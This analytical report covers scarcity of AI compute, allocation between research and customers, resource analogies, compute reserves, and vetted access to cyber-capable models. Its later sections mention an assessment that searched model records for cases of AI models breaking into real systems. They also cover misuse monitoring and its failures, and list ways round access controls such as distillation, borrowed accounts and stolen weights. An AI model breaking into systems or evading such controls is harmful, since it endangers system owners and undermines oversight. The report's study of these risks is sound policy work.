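OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, so it could in principle have doubled the capacity for its customers without buying more chips. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers. Some of the shortage customers face therefore results from developers' decisions about research, though a developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose customers to its competitors.

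Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice. A developer divides its compute among capability research, which makes models stronger, safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm, and customers. Gan starts with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. For a given total amount of compute and a given research model, the speed of capability research depends on the square root of its share:

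new speed ÷ old speed = √(new research share ÷ old research share)

Halving the research share therefore slows research by about 29%. In Gan's main scenario, the developer's compute doubles every six months. Getting from a model that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts takes 18 months at the starting shares and 22.1 months with half the research share. If the chips went to customers, their share would rise from 45% to 70%, giving them 56% more computing during that period, but they would wait longer for better models.

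Gan uses the model to ask where a developer should find more compute for safety research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point when that research finishes and frees its chips for other work, including serving customers. If customers would then have more than 63.5% of all compute, they lose less by giving up some service now. Otherwise, capability research should give up some compute too.

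In one version, customers give up 11.5% of the value of their service during the 18 months and the developer does most of the extra safety work early, which lowers the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result shows how the trade-off works rather than how large the danger is.

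The 63.5% threshold also depends on how much compute goes to research. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that paying customers received at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. Gan argues that capability research would be the cheaper source at such a company, because it becomes cheaper once it takes more than 64% of compute. But the accounts don't establish that research took that much. The 27% figure leaves at least 73% for everything else, which may include free users and safety work, and the 38% figure guarantees only 62%.

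Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to move compute away from capability research to slow the development of more powerful AI. In their example, the shares of compute would change as follows.

| Use of compute | Without the proposal | With the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other uses, including safety and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

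Customers would have about two and a half times as much computing. Capability research would run at about 55% of its previous speed, by Gan's formula. The proposal would ease the shortage for customers at once, but they would wait longer for better models. A company that did this alone would risk falling behind, so it would want proof that its competitors were doing the same.

Dean and Larsen suggest that each company log every job its chips run, classify the jobs, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. The hard part is deciding what counts as capability research. An experiment meant to make a model safer may also make it more capable, and answers written for customers can later become training data. Dean and Larsen count both as capability work. Some customers also insist that a company keep no record of their requests, which makes it harder to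 confirm that the work was done for them.

A company could also do research on someone else's chips or label it as something else. Dean and Larsen think these tactics could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability research might be using 26%. That would still be far below 66%, so an audit could detect a large shift even if it missed a small one.

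Computing capacity taken from research might not all be usable for customers, because chips in a cluster built for training may be less suitable for answering requests. Anthropic has warned investors that its leased computing could prove poorly suited to its needs. Musk's plan to rent chips for Grok and keep Colossus 2 for training shows that SpaceX, by contrast, would rather pay for more capacity to serve customers than take it from research.

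### Why cheaper AI does not end the competition

Efficiency gains can allow existing chips to serve more people. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Research cited by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* found that prices have fallen faster for AI than for any other transformative technology. If this continues, a task that needs a frontier model today will soon run on a much smaller one.

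Lower costs also lead people to use AI more. Suppose the cost of the compute needed to check a contract falls from $1 to 10 cents. A law firm that still checked 1,000 contracts a month would save $900. If it began to check every draft as well, and ran 20,000 checks, it would spend $2,000 and use twice as much compute as before. Economists call this a rebound effect. It can cancel out an efficiency gain, but only if use grows by at least the same factor as the cost falls, which is ten in this example.

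AI agents have produced this kind of growth because better models made it worthwhile to hand over long tasks that people used to do themselves. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reported in August that agent work with long prompts had come to dominate providers' traffic. Businesses' spending on OpenAI's agents had already overtaken their spending on ChatGPT in April. Each agent needs much more computing than a person asking a question, so demand can grow quickly even if the number of users does not.

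Demand for compute may not keep growing so fast. Li and Bye estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. The agents could work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined. Companies would have to find useful work for them and people to check the results. If that takes longer than building data centres, chips could become plentiful for a time.

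Even then, companies could compete for the newest models, because last year's best model, however cheap, is little help to a company whose rival has a better one. Developers can also use efficiency gains to build larger models instead of serving existing ones more cheaply, so the best models may still need a lot of computing power.

Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller models, while the largest are used for work that justifies a high price, such as programming. Someone who wants a letter translated may hardly notice the shortage.

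## How far compute resembles oil, electricity and radio spectrum

Governments keep reserves of oil, plan which customers will lose power first in an electricity shortage, and auction radio frequencies. If compute is similar, they could adapt these policies to it. Whether the policies would work depends on practical details, such as how long compute can be stored and how quickly anyone can produce more.

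### The strategic-resource argument

In 2025, IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* argued that compute now matters as oil and steelmaking capacity once did, because it is scarce, controllable, concentrated, and useful to both economies and armies. In the Second World War, oil gave the Allies a major advantage over Germany and, after the American embargo of 1941, over Japan. IAPS thinks chips could offer similar leverage, since even fewer countries can make the best chips today than could produce oil then.

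The evidence that compute is useful is mostly about spending and test scores. OpenAI spent nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and for more than a decade models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. IAPS gives less evidence that compute wins wars.

IAPS put the American share of AI supercomputing at 75% and China's at 15%. Epoch AI's newer estimates are 72% and about 10%, but they count all AI chips since 2022, so the difference doesn't show that either country has lost ground. China's own production is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

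Control of chip exports to China has been less complete than a wartime embargo. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chips are much easier to smuggle than oil. At $70 a barrel, $3 billion worth of oil would fill about 21 supertankers, but the same value of AI servers would fill a small part of one container ship.

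The 2026 rise in rents for the same model of chip is better evidence of a shortage than the price increase IAPS cited. IAPS pointed out that Nvidia's best GPU cost three times as much as its equivalent five years earlier, after inflation. That is weak evidence of scarcity, because the newer chip also does far more computation. According to Epoch AI, computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, so a fixed amount of computation would have become about 75% cheaper over those five years.

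### Four resources compared

| | Oil | Electricity | Radio spectrum | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Extracted | Generated | A natural range of frequencies | Manufactured chips that run on electricity |
| Storage | Keeps for years | Possible but costly | Impossible | Chips keep, but unused running time is lost |
| Ageing | Little in storage | Power stations last for decades | None | Chips last for several years but soon fall behind newer ones |
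| Substitutes | Gas or electricity for many uses | Few for most uses | Cables, or other frequencies | Older chips, smaller models, human work |
| Concentration | Many producing countries | Many producers, but often one local grid | Each government controls its own | One company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Measurement | Barrels of a given grade | Kilowatt-hours | Megahertz, though some frequencies are more useful | Chips are easy to count, but their output depends on the task |
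| Time to expand | Months for a shale well, years for a large field | Usually years | Fixed, though better equipment can carry more | About two years or more for most data centres, three to five for a chip factory |

Where a resource comes from affects who has to bargain with whom. Gretzinger points out in *The Compute Bloc* that geology scattered oil across many countries, which eventually had to negotiate with one another. So few companies and countries control chip production that Gretzinger thinks they may never have to negotiate with everyone else. They still have to deal with one another, because American designers need Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Dutch machines, and no single country can control chip production the way it could control an oilfield.

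Because compute is manufactured, its supply can also grow much faster than oil's. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while oil production usually grows by a percent or two a year. A country that buys a large share of the world's compute must therefore keep buying to maintain that share.

New software can raise the output of chips that are already running. Quantisation, for example, stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the parameter data a chip has to fetch by three-quarters, so fetching it can be up to four times as fast. No software update could make the petrol already in people's tanks last four times as long. But Epoch AI thinks developers had made most of the easy gains from quantisation by 2025, because common formats already use only 8 or 4 bits.

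### Would a strategic reserve work?

The United States created its Strategic Petroleum Reserve after the oil embargo of the 1970s. It can fill the reserve slowly in good years and empty it quickly in a crisis. Compute can't be stored this way. Suppose a government buys 10,000 GPUs, leaves them idle for a year and then needs them for a week. It gets one week's work from them, not 53. But it can use the chips again the following week, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once.

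Estimates of how long chips last vary widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect who blamed heat and electrical stress. Epoch AI thinks three to six years is more likely. According to Goedecke, a software engineer, Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. A Meta study cited by SpaceDaily found an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, 62% of the chips would still work after five years of use, and unused chips in a warehouse should last longer.

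Even chips that still work lose much of their strategic value. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release. If a government stored 1% of the world's compute and the total grew 2.6-fold a year, the stored chips would make up only 0.06% of the total after three years. They might still run a power grid's software, but they would do little to help the government keep up with a rival.

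OpenAI has proposed a reserve of computing power that would work somewhat like a standby power station. *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Sam Altman favoured a "strategic national reserve of computing power". Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, developed the idea in a letter to congressional leaders the following May. He compared "strategic compute" to the petroleum reserve, while acknowledging differences. He said it should include chips, data centres, energy and trained operators, and that the government would control it and refresh it regularly. He cited the Los Alamos laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

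A reserve like this would shorten the wait in an emergency, but renting 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at the late-November price of $9.52 per chip per hour would cost about $834 million a year, whether or not anyone used them. A long contract should be cheaper. OpenAI would also have a chance to sell its models to the government that built the reserve.

OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) proposed that the government sign long-term contracts for compute. If such a contract let the provider sell the capacity to others until the government called for it, fewer chips would sit idle. The government could also do predictable work early. For example, it can search its software for flaws before an attack and store the repairs, although it cannot store answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

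### Pricing and disconnection, as on a power grid

Peak pricing is the easiest electricity policy to copy, and AI companies already use it, for example by discounting overnight jobs. It may work better for AI than for electricity, because companies can often leave less urgent AI jobs until the night, while families can't easily change when they cook dinner.

Power companies also plan which customers to disconnect first. Supply and demand on a grid must always match, so in a severe shortage the operator cuts off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. Factories that have agreed to interruptions in return for cheaper power may go first, while hospitals usually keep their supply for as long as possible. An overloaded AI service slows down instead of causing a blackout, so the provider has less need to cut anyone off immediately. But if it lost a large data centre, it would still have to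 decide whom to serve.

Unlike a power company, an AI provider can respond to a shortage by cutting its own research. Suppose a provider normally uses 100 units of compute: 40 for research, 10 for jobs that can wait, 35 for ordinary customers and 15 for hospitals and emergency services. If it loses 30 units, it can take them all from research and no customer will notice. If it loses 60, it can stop the research and the jobs that can wait, cut ordinary customers to 25 units and still serve hospitals and emergency services in full.

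AI providers may struggle to tell which customers are essential. A hospital may use AI through a software company, so the AI provider may see only the software company's account. Most customers would also have a reason to call themselves essential. A government could keep a register of services that need priority, as power companies do, and check them in advance. If all providers used the same register, a hospital could switch providers in an emergency without losing its priority. Such a plan would probably do more good than a stockpile of spare chips, because it would cost little until someone needed it.

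### Would an auction work?

Radio transmitters in the same area can interfere with one another, so governments decide who may use each frequency. They can auction licences because the amount of spectrum is fixed and they control the right to use it. The supply of compute, by contrast, is growing quickly, and private companies own most of the chips. A company could auction its own capacity, but the government would have none to sell.

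Governments control some things that data centres need, such as permits and, in some countries, connections to the grid. An auction of grid connections could favour companies ready to build over those merely holding a place in the queue. Spectrum regulators often require the winner to build a network by a certain date or lose the licence, and a similar rule could discourage companies from hoarding electricity connections. An auction would be a poor way to distribute time on public supercomputers, which exist partly for researchers who can't afford commercial prices.

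Regulators sometimes limit how much spectrum one company may hold. A similar cap on compute would need an agreed measure. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a high end about twice the low end, which is too imprecise for enforcing a limit of, say, 10%. Inspections could give better figures. Compute is easier to account for than other resources used in AI, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). But inspectors and companies would still have to agree on how many old chips equal one new one.

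### Could there be an AI oil state?

In 2025 Leicht considered whether a country could become an "AI oil state" by running far more chips than it needed and selling the spare compute. It could earn rent, restrict supply to push up prices, or rescue a country that had fallen behind. Leicht compared such a rescue to the way Qatar gained influence in Germany when Germany needed to replace Russian gas.

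A major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world production. Leicht thought the UAE might reach 5% to 10% of world compute if everything went well, with about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s. Few other places came close. He estimated that the EU's gigafactories and France's larger projects would together have perhaps 2% of world compute in early 2027.

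The UAE is well behind that best case. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no working compute at the main site on November 18, 2026, though Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts in December. By December 8 the builders had finished the first two buildings and were about to start commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the same developer was about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, which Epoch AI says is more than a year late.

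The table estimates the UAE's share of world compute. It starts from the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) and assumes growth of 2.6-fold a year. It leaves out other data centres in the UAE.

| | H100-equivalents in the UAE | World total | UAE share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht's best case, end of 2026 | 2 million | 39 million | 5% |
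| First two buildings, once running | 253,000 | 39 million | 0.6% |
| The same plus Ajman, if it has similar chips | 380,000 | 39 million | 1% |
| Full 1-gigawatt Stargate site, early 2028 | 2 million | 101 million | 2% |

By early 2028 the main site could have as many chips as Leicht imagined for 2026, but they would be a much smaller share of the world's total. The UAE plans to expand the project to 5 gigawatts, which might have brought the share close to 10% if the expansion had been ready by then. At that size, the project could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

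After Iranian attacks, UAE officials wanted to spread the project's later data centres across the country and put some underground, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran had named the main site as a possible target. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or timing, and G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

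Even a larger share might not give the UAE the power of an oil state. Foreign oil companies had to deal with the countries that had oil, but *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies present themselves as the suppliers of the resource. The UAE buys its chips from American companies, and it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres to get them. CEPA, a think tank, compares large chip allocations to agreements on military bases or nuclear cooperation. That seems a better comparison than oil, because the host country gains something valuable but depends on the supplier's continued approval.

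Members of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, can pump less oil to raise the price and sell what they left in the ground later. A cartel of countries that host data centres could not postpone sales in this way, because a data centre that switches off loses that day's income for good. An owner with 2% of world compute could also hardly affect the price, and the United States could stop sending it new chips.

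Chipmakers could restrict supply more effectively, because they could produce less without leaving finished chips idle. TSMC has been expanding instead. The closest thing to OPEC is the US-led group of governments that restricts exports of chipmaking equipment, though it does so to hold back China rather than to raise prices.

The UAE does have an advantage as a place to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks it with the United States at the top of its list of competitive locations, largely because speed matters so much to data centre owners. Leicht also thinks an AI oil state's lasting advantage might be getting chips running quickly when other countries lack power or permits. But the delay in Ajman shows that the UAE's speed is not guaranteed.

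### Does scarcity encourage innovation?

Some critics think the comparison with oil exaggerates the importance of compute. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, John Villasenor of Brookings argued that "Scarcity fosters innovation". In a passage that IAPS quotes, he wrote that American export controls had led Chinese companies to develop very efficient training methods, and that China would have both these methods and plenty of compute once it could make its own leading chips.

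Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. In late 2024 DeepSeek's V3 matched the performance of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that a lack of compute is still not an advantage. If it were, countries would tax imports of AI chips, companies would sell theirs, and universities with few chips would produce many of the best new methods. Instead, governments and companies are buying all the chips they can.

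That reply refutes the claim that less compute is better, but export controls can still achieve less than their supporters hope if the controls push restricted companies to become more efficient. Companies with more chips, though, can copy the same methods and use them to train larger models or serve more people. As an early example of this rebound effect, Litowitz and colleagues cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that James Watt's more efficient steam engine had increased England's use of coal.

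The second part of Villasenor's prediction looks further off. If Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is right, China will fall further behind in chip production through 2028 unless it gets foreign memory. Its companies may keep building good models with limited compute, but they will find it harder to serve as many customers as their American rivals.

Another objection is that a model's performance depends on data, algorithms and compute together. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes this argument and adds that governments focus on compute partly because it suits the export controls they already have. On this view, officials may wrongly treat compute as the most important input because it is the easiest to control.

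IAPS answers that compute is by far the largest expense for AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading companies with available figures. But inputs that cost less may matter just as much. An airline may spend more on fuel than on pilots, but it still can't fly without pilots. Leicht notes that almost every ambitious attempt to catch up with the leading AI developers has failed despite heavy spending, with xAI as a possible exception.

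Compute resembles oil more closely when it is used to run models than when it is used to create them. A company that wants to build a better model can buy chips, hire researchers or improve its data. But once a model exists and its software is efficient, answering ten times as many questions takes roughly ten times as much computing.

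## Is trust in users and hosts also in limited supply?

A company with thousands of idle chips may still be unable to offer a model like Mythos to a new customer. Someone has to check who the customer is and what it wants the model for. The model has to run somewhere thieves cannot easily get into, and someone has to notice if the customer, or a person who has stolen its password, starts attacking other people's computers. "Operational trust" here means justified confidence that people have done these jobs well. The term is not standard, and the companies usually write about "trusted access" or "verification" instead.

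Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, but in late 2026 few customers could get Anthropic's vetted access for security work through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme requires human review of automated safety alerts by default, which Bedrock did not yet support. Only customers exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rules could join through Bedrock, and more chips would not have let the others join.

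### How the restricted programmes grew

Anthropic first offered Mythos to a short list of organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners on April 7, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos to search their own and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which Mythos would cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6.

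In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic picked organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA were among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But ENISA had to wait until September for Mythos 5.

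Two hundred members was still few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected would need such tools. On October 6 it opened a three-tier application system and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier. Every tier includes Mythos, and higher tiers have fewer safeguards. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply for Mythos, which about 50 organisations had in April.

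OpenAI started by giving weaker privileges to a large number of users. In February 2026 it introduced automated identity checks for individuals who wanted its models to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who had been checked most thoroughly could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to help with more sensitive tasks. In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

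The table compares the tiers. A red team is a group that simulates attackers, and an exploit is a working method of breaking in through a flaw.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Main checks | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Identity or business check, secure sign-in | No default limit | Two days |
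| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Also background checks, controlled devices and proof of experience | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Also a joint review with the US government | 25 | None |
| OpenAI Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key | Not given | Not given |
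| OpenAI Red | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Separate approval and stronger verification | Not given | Not given |

Customers need more than money to get access to some AI services. OpenAI tells applicants that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same price per token for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Anthropic therefore rations Mythos, the less restricted version, by eligibility rather than price.

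### The unauthorised access in April

The people who got into Mythos on the day of its announcement belonged to a private online group that collects information about unreleased models. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts Bloomberg's reporting that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was from details leaked earlier. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect beyond them, according to The Next Web.

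David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen. He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. The arithmetic supports him. If each of n people independently has a small chance p of leaking access in a year, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

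With 3,000 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance for each, the probability of at least one occurrence is 26%. With four times as many people, which is about how much Glasswing grew from April to June, it is 70%.

But the April case is weak evidence against adding partners, because the group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, which could have happened in a programme with only five partners. It is more worrying that the group reportedly still had access two weeks after the announcement, so Anthropic's monitoring had either missed the intrusion or failed to stop it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but he was guessing from how easily the group had done it.

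### Which parts of trust can grow quickly?

Identity checks are the easiest part to expand, because a computer can compare a passport with a selfie and customers buy their own security keys, the small devices that prove the right person is signing in. But an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do.

Evidence of good conduct takes longer to build up. To join Anthropic's Red Team tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two certified testers and proof of recent work for a client. A firm founded today could not meet those conditions until late 2027. However, public credit for finding a recent software flaw can replace the other evidence, and a talented newcomer could earn that credit in weeks.

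Reviewers can become a bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set a target of seven business days for reviewing all applications. Anthropic later cut the target to two days for the simpler Defense tier, while high demand pushed the more complicated Red Team reviews past two weeks. If a team can review 100 applications a week and 120 arrive, 200 applicants will be waiting after ten weeks, and a new applicant will have two weeks of reviews ahead of them.

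Anthropic's programme page and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak do not include the number of reviewers or the cost of a review. A rough calculation suggests that cost is not the main obstacle. If 200,000 organisations applied and each review took two hours at $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $40 million and occupy about 220 people for a year. At 20 hours each, they would cost $400 million, which is still less than 3% of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic agreed to pay for xAI's data centres.

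Finding 2,200 people who can judge a red team's work would be harder than paying them. Anthropic also cannot speed up reviews for the Specialized tier by hiring, because the US government takes part in each one. Officials who work with secret intelligence need security clearances, so an agency cannot quickly hire more of them.

One vetted firm can serve many others. Anthropic lets approved security companies apply to use its models for clients, who receive a finished report and never send requests to the model. Checking one company that protects 100 hospitals takes less work than checking all 100 hospitals. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services built on its security models. But a breach at such a company could harm all its clients. OpenAI has also warned that it may see less of what users are doing when they reach its models through another platform.

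### Trusting the host

The host that runs a data centre can do more harm than a customer, who receives only the model's answers and whose account the developer can close. The host has the model's parameters on its machines, and the developer cannot get a stolen copy back. Besides chips, a secure host therefore needs controlled entry, vetted staff and limits on what can leave its network.

Adding these features to an existing data centre is probably quicker than building a new one, but a design that spies cannot defeat may require a new building. Neither company puts a price on secure hosting in its programme rules. Customers can reach Mythos through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have the money and experience to protect it. A country that offers to host data centres in return for access would have to match those companies.

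### Who investigates the alerts?

A company can vet a customer once, but the work of monitoring for misuse grows with every request. Suppose customers send a million requests a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector catches nine of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests. It produces about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 21 full-time reviewers, or 210 if use grows tenfold. If it cuts false alarms to one in 10,000, it needs only two or three reviewers for the original million requests.

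AI can do much of this work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 481 million records of its models, mostly from tests and training, for cases where they had broken into real systems. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, people would have needed more than 400 working years. Some supervision can therefore be done with compute instead of people, so the compute shortage limits it too. Automated review also makes mistakes. An earlier, smaller search missed a break-in from January, which Anthropic found only in August.

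Privacy limits supervision too. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse, but banks and hospitals often want a provider to keep nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to detect misuse without holding these records themselves. OpenAI's system looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrow warning signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's system keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff must handle them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

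Anthropic's arrangement spreads the work of investigating alerts over many companies. It should help an honest bank catch a thief who is using an employee's account. But it gives little protection against a dishonest customer, which would be investigating itself, so it depends on vetting customers well at the start. A small water company may also have nobody to read the alerts.

### Copying a model through its answers

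Developers also have a reason to distrust customers who never ask for anything dangerous. Some may be training a rival model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Ordinary examples of good work, such as correct proofs or well-written programs, are enough for this.

Collecting the examples is cheap. At $40 per million output tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $40,000, plus a little for the questions. The copier still needs chips for training, and a million answers will not capture everything a frontier model can do. But the original developer may have spent billions of dollars on research and training, so even a partial copy could be a bargain.

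Vetting for security work does little to prevent distillation. A filter for hacking or biology will not flag a request to explain algebra. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reported that Fable 5 passed requests about "AI model replication" and several other sensitive subjects to an older model. Such a filter could catch someone who asks how to copy a model, but a distiller doesn't need to mention copying. A developer has to look instead for unusual volumes and patterns of requests, perhaps across many accounts that appear unrelated. That requires keeping some records, and it can lead to limits on heavy users who are doing nothing wrong.

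Distillation is a reasonable ground for restricting ordinary customers if it passes dangerous abilities to people who will remove the safeguards. Developers also have a commercial reason to prevent it, because keeping rivals from learning from their models protects their income whether or not it makes the public safer. Identity checks and volume limits address both concerns and burden customers less than withholding the model from everyone.

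### How trust differs from chip time

Unlike chip time, trust is not used up when someone relies on it. Once Anthropic has verified a hospital, the hospital can use its approval every day without making anyone else less trustworthy. A record of good conduct also usually gets more valuable with age, whereas chips lose value. But the time staff spend reviewing applications and handling alerts is limited in the same way as chip time, because an hour spent on one case can't be spent on another. A rush of applications therefore delays everyone's application.

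Trust also depends on who is judging. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, joined Glasswing in early June. Within days, the White House ordered Anthropic to remove it over alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Anthropic complied at once. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reported that SK Telecom denied any connections to China, though its parent group has large business interests there. Anthropic had approved a customer that American officials would not accept, and better identity checks would not have settled the disagreement.

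Compute and trust differ most in how failures spread. If a provider loses one of ten equal data centres, it loses a tenth of its capacity. When American officials lost confidence in Anthropic's safeguards the same month, every customer lost Fable and Mythos, although all the chips still worked. Trust can also recover faster than a data centre can be replaced. Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend to meet officials, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company began restoring general access less than three weeks after the order.

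Approvals do not transfer easily, either. A company must apply separately for each of its Anthropic accounts, and OpenAI runs its own checks. A shared register of verified defenders would save reviewers from repeating one another's work, but a wrong approval would then apply at every provider.

### Favouritism and appeals

Critics can object that granting access based on trust just means favouring friends. Access to Mythos is worth money to a security company because the company can use it to find flaws that its competitors miss. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Google and Broadcom, all of which had agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power. That does not prove favouritism, since so many people depend on those companies'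 products that any sensible list would have included them. But outsiders could not compare them with the organisations Anthropic left out.

OpenAI accepted much of the objection in April, when it argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria. But its current rules still leave room for judgement. For example, OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", which a famous company will find easier to show than a village clinic.

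Anthropic's October rules were a clear improvement on an invitation list. They specify what evidence each kind of applicant should send and give reasons for refusal, such as the risk that a foreign government could force a customer to hand over its access. Some of the criteria have little to do with whether an applicant is honest. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, while OpenAI counts defence and law-enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users, so OpenAI may trust a police contractor that Anthropic doubts.

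Strict criteria can exclude honest applicants too. From December 15, 2026, even Anthropic's lowest tier requires a sign-in method that resists fake login pages and no longer allows long-lived access keys. These requirements are sensible, but a rural hospital with one computer technician may be unable to meet them, and it is the kind of organisation that most needs help. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which is a better way to address that problem than lowering standards.

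An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days. That helps someone who sent the wrong document, but Anthropic also decides the new application. In a real appeal, the applicant would get specific reasons for the refusal, except where they had to stay secret, and the reviewer would have had no part in the first decision and no stake in the company's sales. Publishing approval rates by country and size of organisation would also help outsiders detect favouritism.

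## Can access be restricted in practice?

A government that limits access to AI for security reasons, or bargains over it with other states, needs a way to withhold it. It can try to restrict access to four things: chips, computing rented from data centres, the services through which developers sell use of their models, and the models' parameters, or weights.

| Point of control | Who can enforce it | How people get round it |
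|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments with influence over chip companies, through export licences | Smuggling, front companies, home-made chips |
| Rented computing | Data centre owners, and governments that can cut off their supply of chips | Hidden ownership, or sites and amounts that the rules don't cover |
| A developer's model service | The developer, under orders from its government if necessary | Borrowed or false accounts, training a copy on the answers |
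| Weights | The developer and its hosts, until someone publishes or steals a copy | Theft, or downloading a rival open-weight model |

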